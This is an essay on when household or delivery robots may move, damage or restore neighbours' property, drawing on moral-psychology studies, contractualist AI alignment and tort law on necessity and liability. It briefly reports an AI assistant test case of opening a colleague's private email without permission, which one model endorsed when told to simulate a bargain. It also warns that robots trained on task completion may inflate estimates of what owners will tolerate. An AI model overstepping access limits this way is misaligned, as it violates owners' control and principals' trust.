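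The 2016 experiments tested whether people's judgments depend on how attached the owners are to their property. In one story, spilled paint is about to ruin five posters, each with a different owner. Someone can stop the paint by laying a sixth person's poster in its path, which uses the poster as a means, or can divert the paint towards the sixth poster, which makes the damage a side effect. In another story, a runaway dolly is about to smash five clocks. All the objects were cheap, but in some versions every object was personally important to its owner, and in others none was. The 391 participants rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

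When the objects had no special importance, participants did not care whether the damage was a means or a side effect. When the objects were important to their owners, participants were less willing to use the sixth object as a means, but no less willing to let it be ruined as a side effect. A second experiment, with 788 people and a story about mugs, produced the same pattern whether or not the mugs were expensive.

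Within each story, the six mugs were all expensive or all cheap, so nobody had to choose between an expensive mug and a cheap one. The result about price therefore doesn't show that people would let a robot destroy an expensive object to save a cheap one. Personal importance was matched in the same way but still had an effect, even though someone who only wanted to preserve as many cherished things as possible would have sacrificed one to save five.

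Suppose water from a burst pipe is spreading towards several flats. A robot that grabs a neighbour's rug to soak up the water uses the rug as a means. A robot that sweeps the water away from five other people's rugs and towards hers damages it as a side effect. If the rug came from her grandmother, these results suggest that people would object more to the grabbing. Virtual bargaining does not easily explain this, because the rug is ruined either way and the neighbour should demand the same compensation. People seem to have a separate objection to treating someone's cherished possession as a tool, which a robot that only estimated compensation would miss.

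### Mending a thing and moving it

Even young children make exceptions to the rule against interfering with other people's property. *Fixing others' property* (Stonehouse, 2019) reports five experiments with 480 children. In the stories, the owner of a broken object leaves for a minute, and another character does something to it without asking. In the first experiment, children aged three to five thought it was good to fix the object but bad to move it. In the next two, children aged four to six found fixing or replacing the object more acceptable than moving it or even looking at it. The fourth found the same pattern, and the relationship between the owner and the other character made no difference. In the fifth, children preferred objective improvements, such as repairs, to changes that were a matter of taste, such as painting the object a preferred colour.

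Adults make the same exception. In a 2021 study by Stonehouse and Friedman, both children and adults accepted repairing or replacing someone's broken property without the owner's knowledge (cited in Smith-Flores, Doerksen and colleagues, *Children consider costs to owners when reasoning about ownership transgressions*).

Smith-Flores and colleagues also tested whether people judge interference by how much the owner loses. They showed short stories to 72 children aged three to eight and 72 adults, who rated each act from 1 (very good) to 4 (very bad). The children's ratings averaged 2.2 for looking at or thinking about someone else's thing, 3.2 for touching it or drawing on it, and 3.6 for taking it home or eating it. Adults also gave the worst ratings to the acts that caused the owner the greatest loss.

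The children judge minor meddling more harshly than American law does, which imposes no liability for touching somebody's crayons without harming them. Their judgments may not count against variant A, in which the robot shifts the bicycle half a metre and puts it back. The characters in these stories touch things for no stated reason, while the robot has groceries to deliver and no other way through. A child who thinks it is bad to move a broken toy might think differently if the toy were blocking a door.

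The results for repairs are more directly useful. They suggest that people would forgive a robot for moving the neighbour's bicycle away from a leak or picking it up after it had fallen over. They give less support for oiling the chain and raising the saddle because the robot has worked out that she would ride more comfortably. English law gives only a narrow privilege to help an owner who hasn't asked, as the case of the woman who moved the dead man's rings shows, so public approval of a repair would not necessarily protect the robot's principal from liability.

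### Building the bargain into a machine

Virtual bargaining began as a theory of how people coordinate without talking. Levine and colleagues describe a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, the first gets 1 and the second gets 11. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Standard game theory allows both matching outcomes, because neither player could gain by switching alone. But the players can see that the first would never agree to B in a negotiation, so they both choose A.

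Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to use the same kind of reasoning. Contractualism is the family of moral theories that judge an act by whether the people affected would agree to it. "Resource-rational" means making good use of limited time, information and computing power. Ideally, everyone affected would negotiate. Since they usually can't, an AI system should choose among substitutes that use fewer resources. It might simulate the negotiation, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or follow a rule that earlier agreements have produced.

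In their experiment, Levine and colleagues told language models to follow an ordinary rule if the case was standard or the stakes were low, and to simulate a bargain if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The reasoning is that rules take little effort to apply and are usually right, because people designed them for common situations. They go wrong in cases nobody foresaw, and when a lot depends on the answer, finding it is worth more effort.

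A bicycle in a corridor is a common obstacle and late groceries are a minor problem, so in variants A, B and C a robot that followed this advice would apply the rule and leave the bicycle alone, unless custom allowed it to do more. Variant D is unusual and the stakes are high, so the robot would consider whether the neighbour would agree to lose a lock to save a life, as nearly anyone would.

The formal model measures an agreement by multiplying together everyone's gains from it, a method that the mathematician John Nash introduced. It makes sense only for arrangements that leave everybody better off than having no deal. Take the version of variant C in which $300 worth of fish will spoil unless the robot cuts the neighbour's lock, at a cost to her of $200. If the resident pays her t dollars, the quantity to maximise is

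(300 − t) × (t − 200)

Any payment between $200 and $300 leaves both better off, and the product of their gains is largest at $250, when each gains $50. If the delay would cost the resident only $50, no payment can leave both better off, so the robot should leave the lock alone.

Virtual bargaining can permit more than the privilege of necessity does. For example, cutting the lock for the fish fails the earlier inequality, yet both neighbours would gain from this deal. The bargain depends on the lock's owner being paid, while necessity can make an act lawful even if she loses by it.

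Nash's method gives a strange price in variant D. If getting help is worth $1,000,000 to the person on the floor, the product of the two parties' gains is largest when the neighbour receives about $500,000 for an $80 lock, so she would profit from somebody else's collapse. A robot could sensibly use an imagined bargain to decide whether to cut the lock, but not to set the neighbour's compensation.

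In variant A, the product is zero at best unless the neighbour gets something in return. She might still agree to a general practice in which everyone's robots may move obstructions and put them back, since she will sometimes want to get down the corridor too. Levine and colleagues allow for this by letting the imagined parties bargain over rules for a class of cases instead of a single act. This is probably the best argument for A based on virtual bargaining. The argument is weaker for B, because few people would accept having to search the basement for their belongings in exchange for a tidier corridor.

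The model scores each method as the expected product of the gains minus the method's cost, such as computing time or the trouble of asking people. But multiplying two gains in dollars gives squared dollars, so it makes no sense to subtract a cost in dollars from the result. Measuring everything in cents could change which method scores highest. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible approach, and the advice to think harder when more is at stake does not depend on it.

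Some evidence suggests that people like the compromises produced by multiplying each group's benefits together. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked participants to choose among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one example, a proposal saves the groups $1, $101 and $101 on a medical visit, and another saves each group $51. Adding the savings favours the unequal proposal, by $203 to $153, while multiplying them favours the equal one, by 132,651 to 10,201. In a set of cases where the two methods disagreed, 54% of answers followed multiplication and 17% followed addition. When participants had charts to help, between 67% and 76% of answers followed multiplication. But every group gained something from every proposal, and nobody had to give up anything they owned, so the results are only weak evidence about when a robot may impose a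 loss.

Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) propose a different model for machines in the home in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an act is permissible if it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The machine lists each affected person's reasons for and against an act, gives each reason a weight, and follows the weightiest one, without adding reasons together. In their worked example, a home assistant must decide whether to tell someone's partner that the person secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's interest in making informed choices has a weight of 2, so the assistant keeps quiet. Explicit consent from the smoker would cancel the privacy objection.

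For the bicycle, the neighbour's wish to control her own property might weigh 3 and the resident's wish for prompt groceries 2. Twenty residents waiting for groceries would still not outweigh her, but one person who had collapsed would. This result is sensible, but the weights are hard to find, and designers would usually have to assign or infer them. The model also applies to one act at a time, so the hundredth time a robot moved the bicycle would count the same as the first.

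Scanlon's theory also conflicts with the finding about the unreasonable neighbour. He counts only reasons that anyone in the same position could give, which excludes a person's peculiar preferences, but participants in Study 3b gave those preferences weight. A robot built on the theory alone might override an eccentric owner's wishes when most people would respect them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting the weights differ from person to person.

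### Can language models predict these judgments?

A robot that simulates bargaining must predict what people will accept, and many robots now use language models to interpret their surroundings. In an early test by Jin and colleagues, language models had to predict whether people would tend to keep to a rule or allow an exception in each of 148 cases. The test used the Hank judgments, along with cases about jumping queues and a summer camp's rule against "cannonballing" into a pool.

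The researchers asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, a series of questions based on contractualist reasoning. They had varied features of the cases, including the rule's purpose, who would benefit from breaking it and who would suffer. Over the whole set, this method beat the best existing model by 6.2 percentage points on F1, a score that penalises both missed exceptions and false ones. The models are long obsolete, but the data are still useful. People allowed an exception in only 11 of the 54 property cases, so a program that never allowed one would have been right about 80% of the time, but wrong in the cases that matter most, such as those in which a child's life was at risk.

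Levine and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, all from 2025. They developed their prompts on stories about Hank, in which the stranger might offer $1 million to swap one flower for a plastic one, or ten cents to pour concrete down the drains. They then used 240 stories about AI agents. In one, an assistant could unblock a project and secure everyone's bonuses by opening an unreachable colleague's private email archive. DeepSeek R1 answered no when the prompt asked only for a yes or no, but yes when told to simulate a negotiation.

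Across all four models, simulated bargaining was almost perfectly accurate but produced the most text. Following rules was quick and worked well in the easy cases, but often failed in the hard ones, where breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between.

"Accurate" here means agreeing with labels that the researchers wrote. They marked an exception as correct whenever it served everyone's mutual benefit, and the bargaining prompt told the models to maximise mutual benefit and ignore other ideas about morality. The near-perfect scores therefore show that the models could follow that instruction, not that people would approve of the result. Many might disapprove, since over 40% of participants in the original Hank study rejected even the slightest damage for the largest sum, although they might mind less about one plastic flower.

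### Would have agreed and did agree

The oldest objection to virtual bargaining is that imagined consent is not consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised it in the 1970s against John Rawls's theory of justice. If I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I did not know it was valuable, you still have no right to take it for $100 on Wednesday, after I have found out. Similarly, a robot that takes a neighbour's bicycle without asking deprives her of a decision that was hers to make, even if she would have lent it.

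One reply is that virtual bargaining can test whether the usual rule still serves its purpose, even if it doesn't count as consent. The rule against touching other people's things exists mainly to protect owners, and there is little point in protecting the neighbour from an act she would have welcomed. This reply is partly right, but the rule also protects the owner's authority to decide. A robot that could have asked her but relied on a model of her instead has ignored that authority, however good the model is. In Studies 2 and 3, Hank could not reach the owner before the stranger's deadline, so the results do not support guessing when there is time to ask.

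The many people who wanted Hank to refuse may share Dworkin's worry, but Levine and colleagues suggest other explanations. Some may have expected the neighbour to be outraged, or thought that keeping to rules is valuable even when the parties would agree to an exception. Evidence that the neighbour would be happy should change the minds of those who only feared outrage. Study 3b suggests that such evidence does change some people's minds, but the study cannot show how many of the others object on principle.

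People also misjudge what others would accept. The Hank stories make the guess unusually easy, because it depends only on one sum of money. A real owner may have reasons to refuse that nobody else could know. Her bicycle may, for example, have stood in the same place since her husband died. The robot could guess cautiously by supposing that the owner is more attached to the thing than nine owners in ten, as Levine and colleagues assumed their participants did. Up to one owner in ten would still have refused. A wrong guess matters little if the robot has moved a bicycle half a metre, but much more if it has thrown something away, so the robot needs to be much surer of the owner's agreement before doing anything it cannot undo.

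The most serious practical objection is that whoever guesses whether the owner would agree often gains from guessing yes. Levine and colleagues imagine a stranger offering Hank money to bleach his neighbour's lawn, and Hank persuading himself that the neighbour never liked the lawn and would be glad. A robot has no use for the money, but its principal wants the groceries and its maker wants a product that finishes its tasks. If the maker trains it mainly to finish deliveries, its estimates of what neighbours will tolerate could rise without anyone intending it.

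If the principal had to pay what the owner would really have demanded, guessing low would no longer save money and would be much less tempting. But owners would then have a reason to exaggerate. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their model, where people could overstate their preferences to make their arguments win. It is safer to have someone other than the principal set the robot's estimates, and to check them against what owners say when they learn what the robot did.

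All of these problems get worse as the number of robots grows. The prompt that told language models to simulate a bargain also told them to assume that their answer would set no precedent. That assumption may be fair for Hank, who will probably never meet another mysterious stranger, but it is false for a robot that runs the same software as ten thousand others. A guess that lets one of them move a bicycle will let all of them do it. The neighbour might agree to let one robot move her bicycle one evening but refuse to let every delivery robot in the city move it whenever it was in the way.

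## What must be restored, reported and paid for afterwards?

A robot that cuts a neighbour's lock to reach someone who has collapsed may have done nothing wrong, but the neighbour still has a broken lock. The best-known case on whether anyone must compensate the owner for such a loss involves a ship, and lawyers and philosophers still disagree about it.

### The ship that stayed at the dock

On 27 November 1905, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm began. By ten that night the crew had finished unloading, but the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and was still rising. The ship signalled for a tug, but none could come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock rather than cast off and let it drift, and whenever a rope frayed or broke they replaced it, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept lifting the ship and throwing it against the dock.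 The dock's owners sued for $1,200, arguing that staying was negligent, and a jury put the damage at $500.

The Minnesota Supreme Court decided the appeal in 1910, in *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company*. It found no negligence and thought the crew had shown good judgment by staying, but it upheld the $500 award because they had deliberately held the ship where it would damage the dock, to save the ship at the dock owners' expense. If the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, the ship's owners would have owed nothing. The court compared the crew to a starving man who takes food, who may be morally innocent but should pay once he can.

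Another of the court's comparisons, which Sussmann quotes, is closer to a robot's situation. If the crew had found an expensive cable on the dock and used it to moor the ship, nobody would have denied that the cable's owner could recover its value.

Two judges dissented. Judge Lewis reasoned that the ship was at the dock lawfully when the storm broke and could not safely leave, so the damage was an "inevitable accident". In his view, someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to moor there takes the risk that a storm will trap one of them, and replacing the ropes did not change that. Christie points out that the dissenters read the majority as accepting that the ship's owners would have owed nothing if the original ropes had held. It does seem odd that whether the owners owe $500 should depend on the quality of the rope. In 1967, a Canadian court dismissed a claim over a Newfoundland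 wharf that a ship had crushed in a similar storm, and said it would lean towards the dissent if it had to choose.

A robot's principal can get little help from the dissent, because the dock owners had agreed to take ships, while the neighbour didn't agree to anything by locking up her bicycle. A robot that fetches bolt cutters also acts as deliberately as a crew that takes somebody else's cable.

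The law professor Francis Bohlen later called the majority's position an "incomplete privilege". According to Sussmann, Bohlen meant that the owner has no right to stop the act or to sue over a harmless intrusion, but can recover the cost of any material damage.

### Why a justified act can leave a debt

It is not obvious how someone can act rightly and still owe compensation. In *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, Feinberg (1977) describes a backpacker caught in a mountain blizzard who finds a locked cabin, boarded up for the winter. She smashes a window, shelters there for three days, eats the owner's food and burns his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks that she is plainly justified, and that almost everyone would agree she owes the owner for the window, food and furniture.

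Thomson (1977), in *Self-Defense and Rights*, describes a child who will die without protein when the only source is a steak in a locked freezer on the porch of someone who is away and out of reach. A rescuer may break in, but has to pay for the freezer and replace the steak. An emergency exception to the owner's right would explain why the rescuer does no wrong, but Thomson argues that it would leave the debt unexplained. With such an exception, the rescuer would have done nothing that the owner had a right against, so there would be nothing to pay for.

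Thomson therefore separates infringing a right from violating it. A person infringes a right by doing something that someone else has a right against, and violates it only if the act is also wrong or unjust. The rescuer infringes the freezer owner's right without violating it. Feinberg applies the same distinction to the cabin. He adds that if the owner had no right in the emergency, the backpacker might offer him sympathy or charity but could not owe him compensation.

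Coleman makes the same argument with his example of Hal, who takes Carla's insulin while she is out, after checking that he is leaving enough for her daily dose. As Christie reports the argument, Hal only infringes Carla's right when he takes the insulin, but he would violate it if he then failed to compensate her. So if a robot can break things in an emergency but has no way to tell the owner or arrange compensation, its makers have left out part of what makes the breaking acceptable.

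Thomson's argument persuades only people who already agree that the rescuer should pay. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) denies that infringing a right creates a special duty to compensate. In one of his cases, a computer glitch sends an email from the owner's account giving someone permission to do something. The recipient reasonably relies on it, and the owner suffers a loss. He thinks making the recipient bear the whole loss is as unfair as leaving it all with the owner, so they should share it, though only the recipient would owe an apology.

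His argument is appealing when nobody gains from the act. It is weaker for the *Reynolds*, whose owners kept a valuable ship. Spafford replies that justice already requires people to share such gains. He relies on luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be worse off than others except through choices they can fairly be held responsible for. But shipping companies and grocery customers do not share their gains this way, and until they do, halving the neighbour's compensation would leave her paying for somebody else's benefit.

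### Property destroyed to save a life

Christie accepts that someone who sacrifices another person's property to save their own should pay for it. But he says no one has a legal duty to pay for property destroyed to save a life, as long as neither the rescuer nor the person rescued was at fault for the danger. *Vincent* does not settle the point, because the crew's lives were not at risk. One witness said that if the ship had left, at worst it would have run aground on mudflats.

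Christie's main authority is *Mouse's Case*, about the casket thrown from the barge. The court said the casket's owner could sue the ferryman if he had overloaded the barge, but everyone had to bear their own loss if only the storm was to blame. Christie also cites *Southport*, where the House of Lords held that the tanker's owners were not liable for the oil that fouled the shore. Under maritime law, the owners of the ship and its cargo share the cost of goods thrown overboard, but the people whose lives were saved contribute nothing.

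These cases support variant D less strongly than they seem to. The casket's owner was on the barge, so throwing the casket overboard helped to save his life too, whereas the neighbour asleep in her flat gains nothing from the rescue in the corridor. In *Southport*, the courts also found that the tanker's owners were not negligent, and the oil drifted ashore, while the robot cuts the lock directly.

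There is also little authority on the other side. Christie finds that the Restatements cite no case in which a court awarded compensation for property destroyed to save a life. In the nearest later case, *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), the court relied on the Restatement itself when it made a Texas driver pay for $270 of damage caused by swerving onto someone's land to avoid an oncoming vehicle.

Section 263 of the Restatement makes a person who uses the privilege liable for the harm, even if they acted to help a third person. One of its illustrations, which Sussmann reprints, is close to Coleman's insulin case. A pharmacist refuses to sell the only available medicine that will save a patient's life. The patient may take the medicine but has to pay its value.

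In variant D, the neighbour can recover the price of her lock under § 263, and Thomson's and Feinberg's accounts also give her a moral claim to it. Christie's account gives her no legal claim. He finds it especially absurd to charge a rescuer who was in no danger, because the prospect of paying discourages people from helping. He also mentions that, on the legal scholar Ernest Weinrib's account, the Talmud requires people to pay for property they destroy to save themselves but not for property they destroy while rescuing others.

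Having to pay for a window may discourage a passer-by from smashing it, but a robot will hesitate only if somebody has designed it to. A company that expected to pay for every lock its robots broke might make them more cautious, although $80 is very little compared with a life. The neighbour can also be entitled to payment from someone other than the rescuer, so rescuers can be protected without leaving her with the loss.

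Christie thinks that destroying property to save a life creates moral obligations, but he doubts that they always amount to the replacement price. A nearly penniless survivor may not have to spend their last money on compensation, and a rich owner might find an offer of money insulting. The survivor sometimes owes more than the full price and sometimes only thanks. A robot cannot easily tell which applies, so it would do better to have payment offered every time and let the owner decline it.

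### From a veto to a price

Economists and economically minded lawyers explain the payment without appealing to infringed rights. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish two ways of protecting an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy the thing if they pay a value set by a court or other public body, even if the holder would have asked for more. The same house can have both kinds of protection, since a private buyer needs the owner's agreement but a government using eminent domain does not.

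On this reading, an emergency replaces the neighbour's right to refuse with a right to compensation. Normally, nobody may cut her lock without her consent, but in variant D she can only claim the $80, even if she would have demanded $500 to agree.

The case for changing the rule is that bargaining is sometimes impractical. TOTM's short introduction to *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* explains that property rules suit situations where a thing is hard to value in advance and bargaining is easy, while liability rules suit those where the thing is easier to value and bargaining is hard. A captain in a gale has no time to negotiate, and the owner of the only dock could demand nearly the value of the ship. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) adds that letting people take a thing and pay damages can produce the same result a bargain would have.

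Making the ship's owners pay also gives their crew a reason to weigh the damage to the dock against the risk of leaving. Calabresi and Melamed would generally put a loss on whoever can best judge whether the benefit is worth it. The crew of the *Reynolds* knew what leaving would risk and could see what staying was doing to the dock. If the owners must pay $500 for damage to the dock, the crew should stay only when leaving threatens a larger loss. If the owners didn't have to pay, the crew might do the same damage to save $50 worth of paint.

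This reasoning works less well when a life is at stake, because nobody wants a rescuer to hesitate over the price of a lock. The better reason for paying in that case is that the neighbour should not have to fund the rescue alone.

The economic reading also explains why a robot cannot make variant C acceptable by taping $80 to the neighbour's door. The robot could have knocked and asked her, so it had no reason to remove her veto. If a robot carried a price list of other people's belongings and broke whatever was worth breaking at the listed price, everyone in the building would lose their veto.

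Both readings support paying for the lock, but they differ about what else is due. If the payment is a price, the neighbour has no complaint once she has received it. Suppose carrying her bicycle back upstairs would take $30 of the robot's time, and a court would value her inconvenience at $20. On a strictly economic view, the robot should leave the bicycle in the basement and send her $20. Most people would find that outrageous, because the bicycle is hers and she wants it back. The idea of an infringed right explains that reaction better than the idea of a price does.

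### Putting back, guarding, telling and recording

According to Spafford, the legal philosopher John Gardner holds that the reason for a duty remains after someone has failed to perform it. A passenger who forgets to pay for a bus ride can no longer pay before travelling, but the reason for paying, to keep the buses running, is now a reason to post the company a cheque. Gardner's view suggests how one infringement can create several duties. The neighbour's right protects her interests in having her bicycle stay where she left it, in the same condition and under her control. When a robot has moved the bicycle, those interests become reasons to put it back, look after it in the meantime and tell her what happened.

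Spafford objects that the surviving reason seems to apply to everybody, so it does not explain why only the person who broke the duty must act on it. This is a problem for the duty to pay, since anyone could provide the money. It matters less for the practical duties, because the robot may have the only record in the building of where the bicycle is now and how it stood before.

Restoration means returning a thing to its earlier place and condition, and it should happen as soon as the reason for moving it has ended. The porter in *Bushel v. Miller* got into trouble because he delayed, leaving another man's parcels by the door. The robot needs a record of the scene to restore it, so it should take a picture before it touches anything, unless the few seconds this takes could endanger someone's life. It also has to check that putting the thing back still makes sense. For example, a robot that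 has moved a neighbour's bicycle out of a corridor should wait to return it if paramedics are using the corridor, and should leave it alone if the neighbour has since moved it herself.

Until the bicycle is back, the robot has custody of it and should guard it. In variant D, cutting the lock exposes the bicycle to theft. The robot can remove most of the risk by fitting a spare lock and putting the key through the neighbour's letterbox. The person on the floor comes first, so this may have to wait until someone else is looking after them.

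The law on parked cars is a good model for telling the owner about damage. Section 20002 of California's Vehicle Code requires a driver who damages an unattended car to stop and either find its owner or leave a written note in a conspicuous place on it. The note must give the names and addresses of the driver and of the owner of the vehicle that did the damage, and explain what happened. The driver must also inform the police without unnecessary delay. These duties apply whether or not the driver was at fault. If a parked car rolls away with nobody in it and causes damage, whoever parked it must give the notice.

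The section would not normally apply to a household robot that moves a bicycle, but the reasons for it do. The owner is absent and may never find out who was responsible, and the person who knows would often prefer to leave quietly. The robot should leave a note of what it did and why, where the thing is now, what damage it noticed, and how to reach a person who can answer for its actions. If the note is left in a shared corridor, it should not mention that an $800 bicycle is unlocked. The robot should send that detail in a private message or put it under the neighbour's door.

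The note should also express regret. Feinberg thinks it appropriate for the backpacker to give the cabin's owner thanks and regrets as well as money. Spafford observes that an adequate apology, unlike a payment, requires understanding what one did wrong. A robot probably lacks this understanding, so its principal should sign the apology.

The duty to report to the police suggests that the robot should also keep a record that neither side controls. It should include the pictures from before and after, what the robot saw, whom it tried to contact, and when. The neighbour could use it to check whether cutting the lock was necessary. The principal would need it if the person on the floor turned out to be a plumber at work. The principal must not be able to edit the record, or it would be worth little to either of them.

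Payment should cover the actual loss that remains after restoration, which can differ from the loss the robot expected when it decided to act. Before the robot cut the lock, the expected damage was $120, which is the $80 lock plus a 5% chance of losing an $800 bicycle. The actual damage is $80 if the bicycle is not lost and $880 if it is. If every owner received $120, the total would be right over many cases, but 95 owners in 100 would get $40 too much and the other five would get $760 too little.

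### The bicycle in the basement

In variant B, no emergency justifies the move, so these duties arise because the move was wrong. Carrying them out limits the harm but does not make the move acceptable.

Once the groceries are inside, the robot should bring the bicycle back up, even though that leaves the corridor as cluttered as before. The principal's wish for a tidy corridor does not entitle the robot to keep the neighbour's bicycle downstairs. If the robot's battery is too low for it to climb the stairs again, the principal should carry the bicycle up or ask someone else to.

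Meanwhile, the robot should keep the bicycle somewhere safe from thieves that the neighbour can still reach, which rules out a locked basement if she has no key. It should leave a note where the bicycle stood or on her door, because she won't see a note on the bicycle until she has found the bicycle. The note should be there before she is likely to leave for work. If she misses the note and takes a $25 taxi, the principal should pay the fare.

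The robot should tell her that it moved the bicycle even if it returns it within ten minutes, before she has noticed, because she may find a bent spoke a week later and have no idea how it happened. If the robot only moves the bicycle half a metre and back, as in variant A, an entry in a log that she can consult is probably enough, provided she knows the log exists. A message about every nudge would soon become a nuisance.

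### Losses that money does not repair

Suppose the furniture in Feinberg's cabin included a chair that the owner's late father had carved. A court would probably award the owner little more than the price of an ordinary chair for its loss. TOTM justifies property rules by the difficulty of valuing a thing in advance. That reason applies strongly to such objects, so a robot should be especially reluctant to override an owner's veto over them. If it has to burn or break something in an emergency and has a choice, it should use whatever looks mass-produced. Afterwards it should keep the pieces of anything it broke, even a mug, because the owner may want to glue them back together.

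A robot that moves a guest's letters or medicines to clean a bedside table can return them to exactly the same spot, but if it has shown the principal what they are, nobody can undo the loss of privacy. The duties to record and report the move can make this loss worse. A photograph taken beforehand may show the label on a pill bottle, and a message telling the principal that the guest's antidepressants are now in the bathroom cabinet would be accurate and very harmful. The robot should tell the guest and not the principal. It should also blur any text in the photograph, and delete the photograph once the guest has confirmed that everything is in its place.

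Some arrangements matter only to the person who made them. Suppose a housemate has spread eighty index cards across the dining table to plan a book, and a robot stacks them to lay the table. Every card is intact and the paper is worth almost nothing, so she would have trouble proving a loss under § 218 of the Restatement, but she may have lost a week's work. A blind resident who finds the kettle by reaching for it has a similar problem when a robot tidies it away.

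A robot can handle arrangements like these better than most people can. It can slide the cards onto a board and carry them off undisturbed, or photograph the table and later return each card to within about a centimetre of its original position. But it cannot see the order of cards inside a pile or know that a gap marks a missing chapter, so it should ask her before moving them if it can. If it has to clear the table in a hurry because water is coming through the ceiling, it should give her the photograph so she can rebuild most of the layout herself.

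## Who is liable when a robot damages or loses someone's things?

The neighbour wants $80 for the bicycle lock that the robot cut. She cannot sue the robot because it has no legal personality, so her claim has to be against a person or a company. But trespass and conversion, the torts that fit best, both require an intentional act, and neither the resident who wanted the groceries nor the maker who sold the robot intended to do anything to her bicycle.

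Some legal scholars would fill this gap by making AI agents legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan argues against that in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Corporations, rivers and Hindu idols can all have legal personality, but they act through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. If a robot had legal personality but no such officeholder, the neighbour could name the robot in her claim, but there would be nobody to answer it.

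In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) treat an AI system's legal status and the attribution of its conduct as separate questions. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a particular legal rule should treat that conduct as intentional. As the law firm Jones Walker summarises it, the conduct can be attributed to developers, deployers, integrators or users without the system becoming a legal person. A court would still have to choose among these parties.

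### The principal's order

A person who tells a robot to move a bicycle out of the way intends the robot to touch it, and is liable much as if they had pushed it with a long pole. Liability is harder to decide when the person only says "Bring me the groceries" and the robot moves the bicycle to get to them, because the instruction doesn't mention the bicycle.

American tort law partly covers this case. Under § 8A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who acts knowing that a consequence is certain or substantially certain counts as having intended it. On the first evening, the resident does not know that the bicycle is in the way. If the resident has read in the robot's log that it moved the bicycle on nine evenings running, the tenth move is probably intentional. But a resident who knows that a bicycle blocks the corridor about one night in five is at most careless. The rule therefore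 does not cover unfamiliar obstacles, which a robot is most likely to misjudge.

### The robot as a kind of employee

Under vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior*, employers are liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Applied to a robot, this rule would make the resident liable for what it did, whether or not they had thought about the bicycle. But the rule requires the employee to have committed a tort, and a robot without intentions cannot commit an intentional one.

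In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) treat AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but lack human intentions. They argue that when the law considers a person's actual state of mind, the best reason is usually to protect liberty. For example, American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation claims so that fear of being sued does not silence valuable speech. Because a program has no liberty to protect, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people behind it to objective standards. They argue that, in general, using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

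They suggest that a court can either presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it did, or ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright. For other people's belongings, the two techniques can give opposite results. Suppose a robot puts a guest's coat in the charity bag after a well-founded but wrong guess about whose it is. If the court presumes that the robot meant to take the coat, the host pays, just as if the host had bagged it by hand. If the court asks only whether everyone behaved reasonably, the guest gets nothing, because everyone did. Presuming intention fits Ayres and Balkin's general principle better.

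An objective standard would also help a principal who relies on the defense of necessity but was asleep when the robot mistook the plumber for a casualty. A court could ask what a reasonable person would have believed from the robot's camera footage.

It is less clear that a householder resembles an employer. An employer chooses, trains and directs its staff, while the owner of a home robot can choose it and give it orders but usually cannot retrain it. The robot may be more like a cleaner from an agency. If the cleaner breaks a neighbour's vase, the agency is normally liable, not the householder who booked the visit. A robot on a monthly subscription, running software that its maker updates, seems very similar to the agency's cleaner.

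### Carelessness

The neighbour can avoid the problem of intention by suing for negligence. She would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. For example, the resident might have ignored a warning that the robot confuses guests' coats with the household's, and let it fill charity bags after a party. Or the maker might have trained the robot only on homes where everything left lying about belonged to the owner.

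Ayres and Balkin also assign responsibility to people who host a program for others to use. By analogy, a landlord who provides a shared delivery robot should make it reasonably safe for everyone in the building, including tenants who never order anything.

A negligence claim fails if everyone took reasonable care. If a robot identifies the owner of a coat correctly 99 times in 100, a court may decide that this was careful enough, and the guest whose coat it matched to the wrong person would get no compensation.

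### Defects in the robot

A maker can also be liable if the robot was defective. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design, and instructions or warnings. Ayres and Balkin think defective design is the best analogy for a badly trained AI program. Courts often test a design by comparing its risks with its benefits and with the cost of a safer alternative.

Suppose a robot can ask a human to look at its camera feed before each cut, and each check costs the maker $2. If one cut in twenty would otherwise be a mistake, and each mistake costs the owner $200, each check prevents an average loss of $10, so a maker that left out the check would have trouble defending the design.

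The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules, so different laws could apply to two identical robots in the same building.

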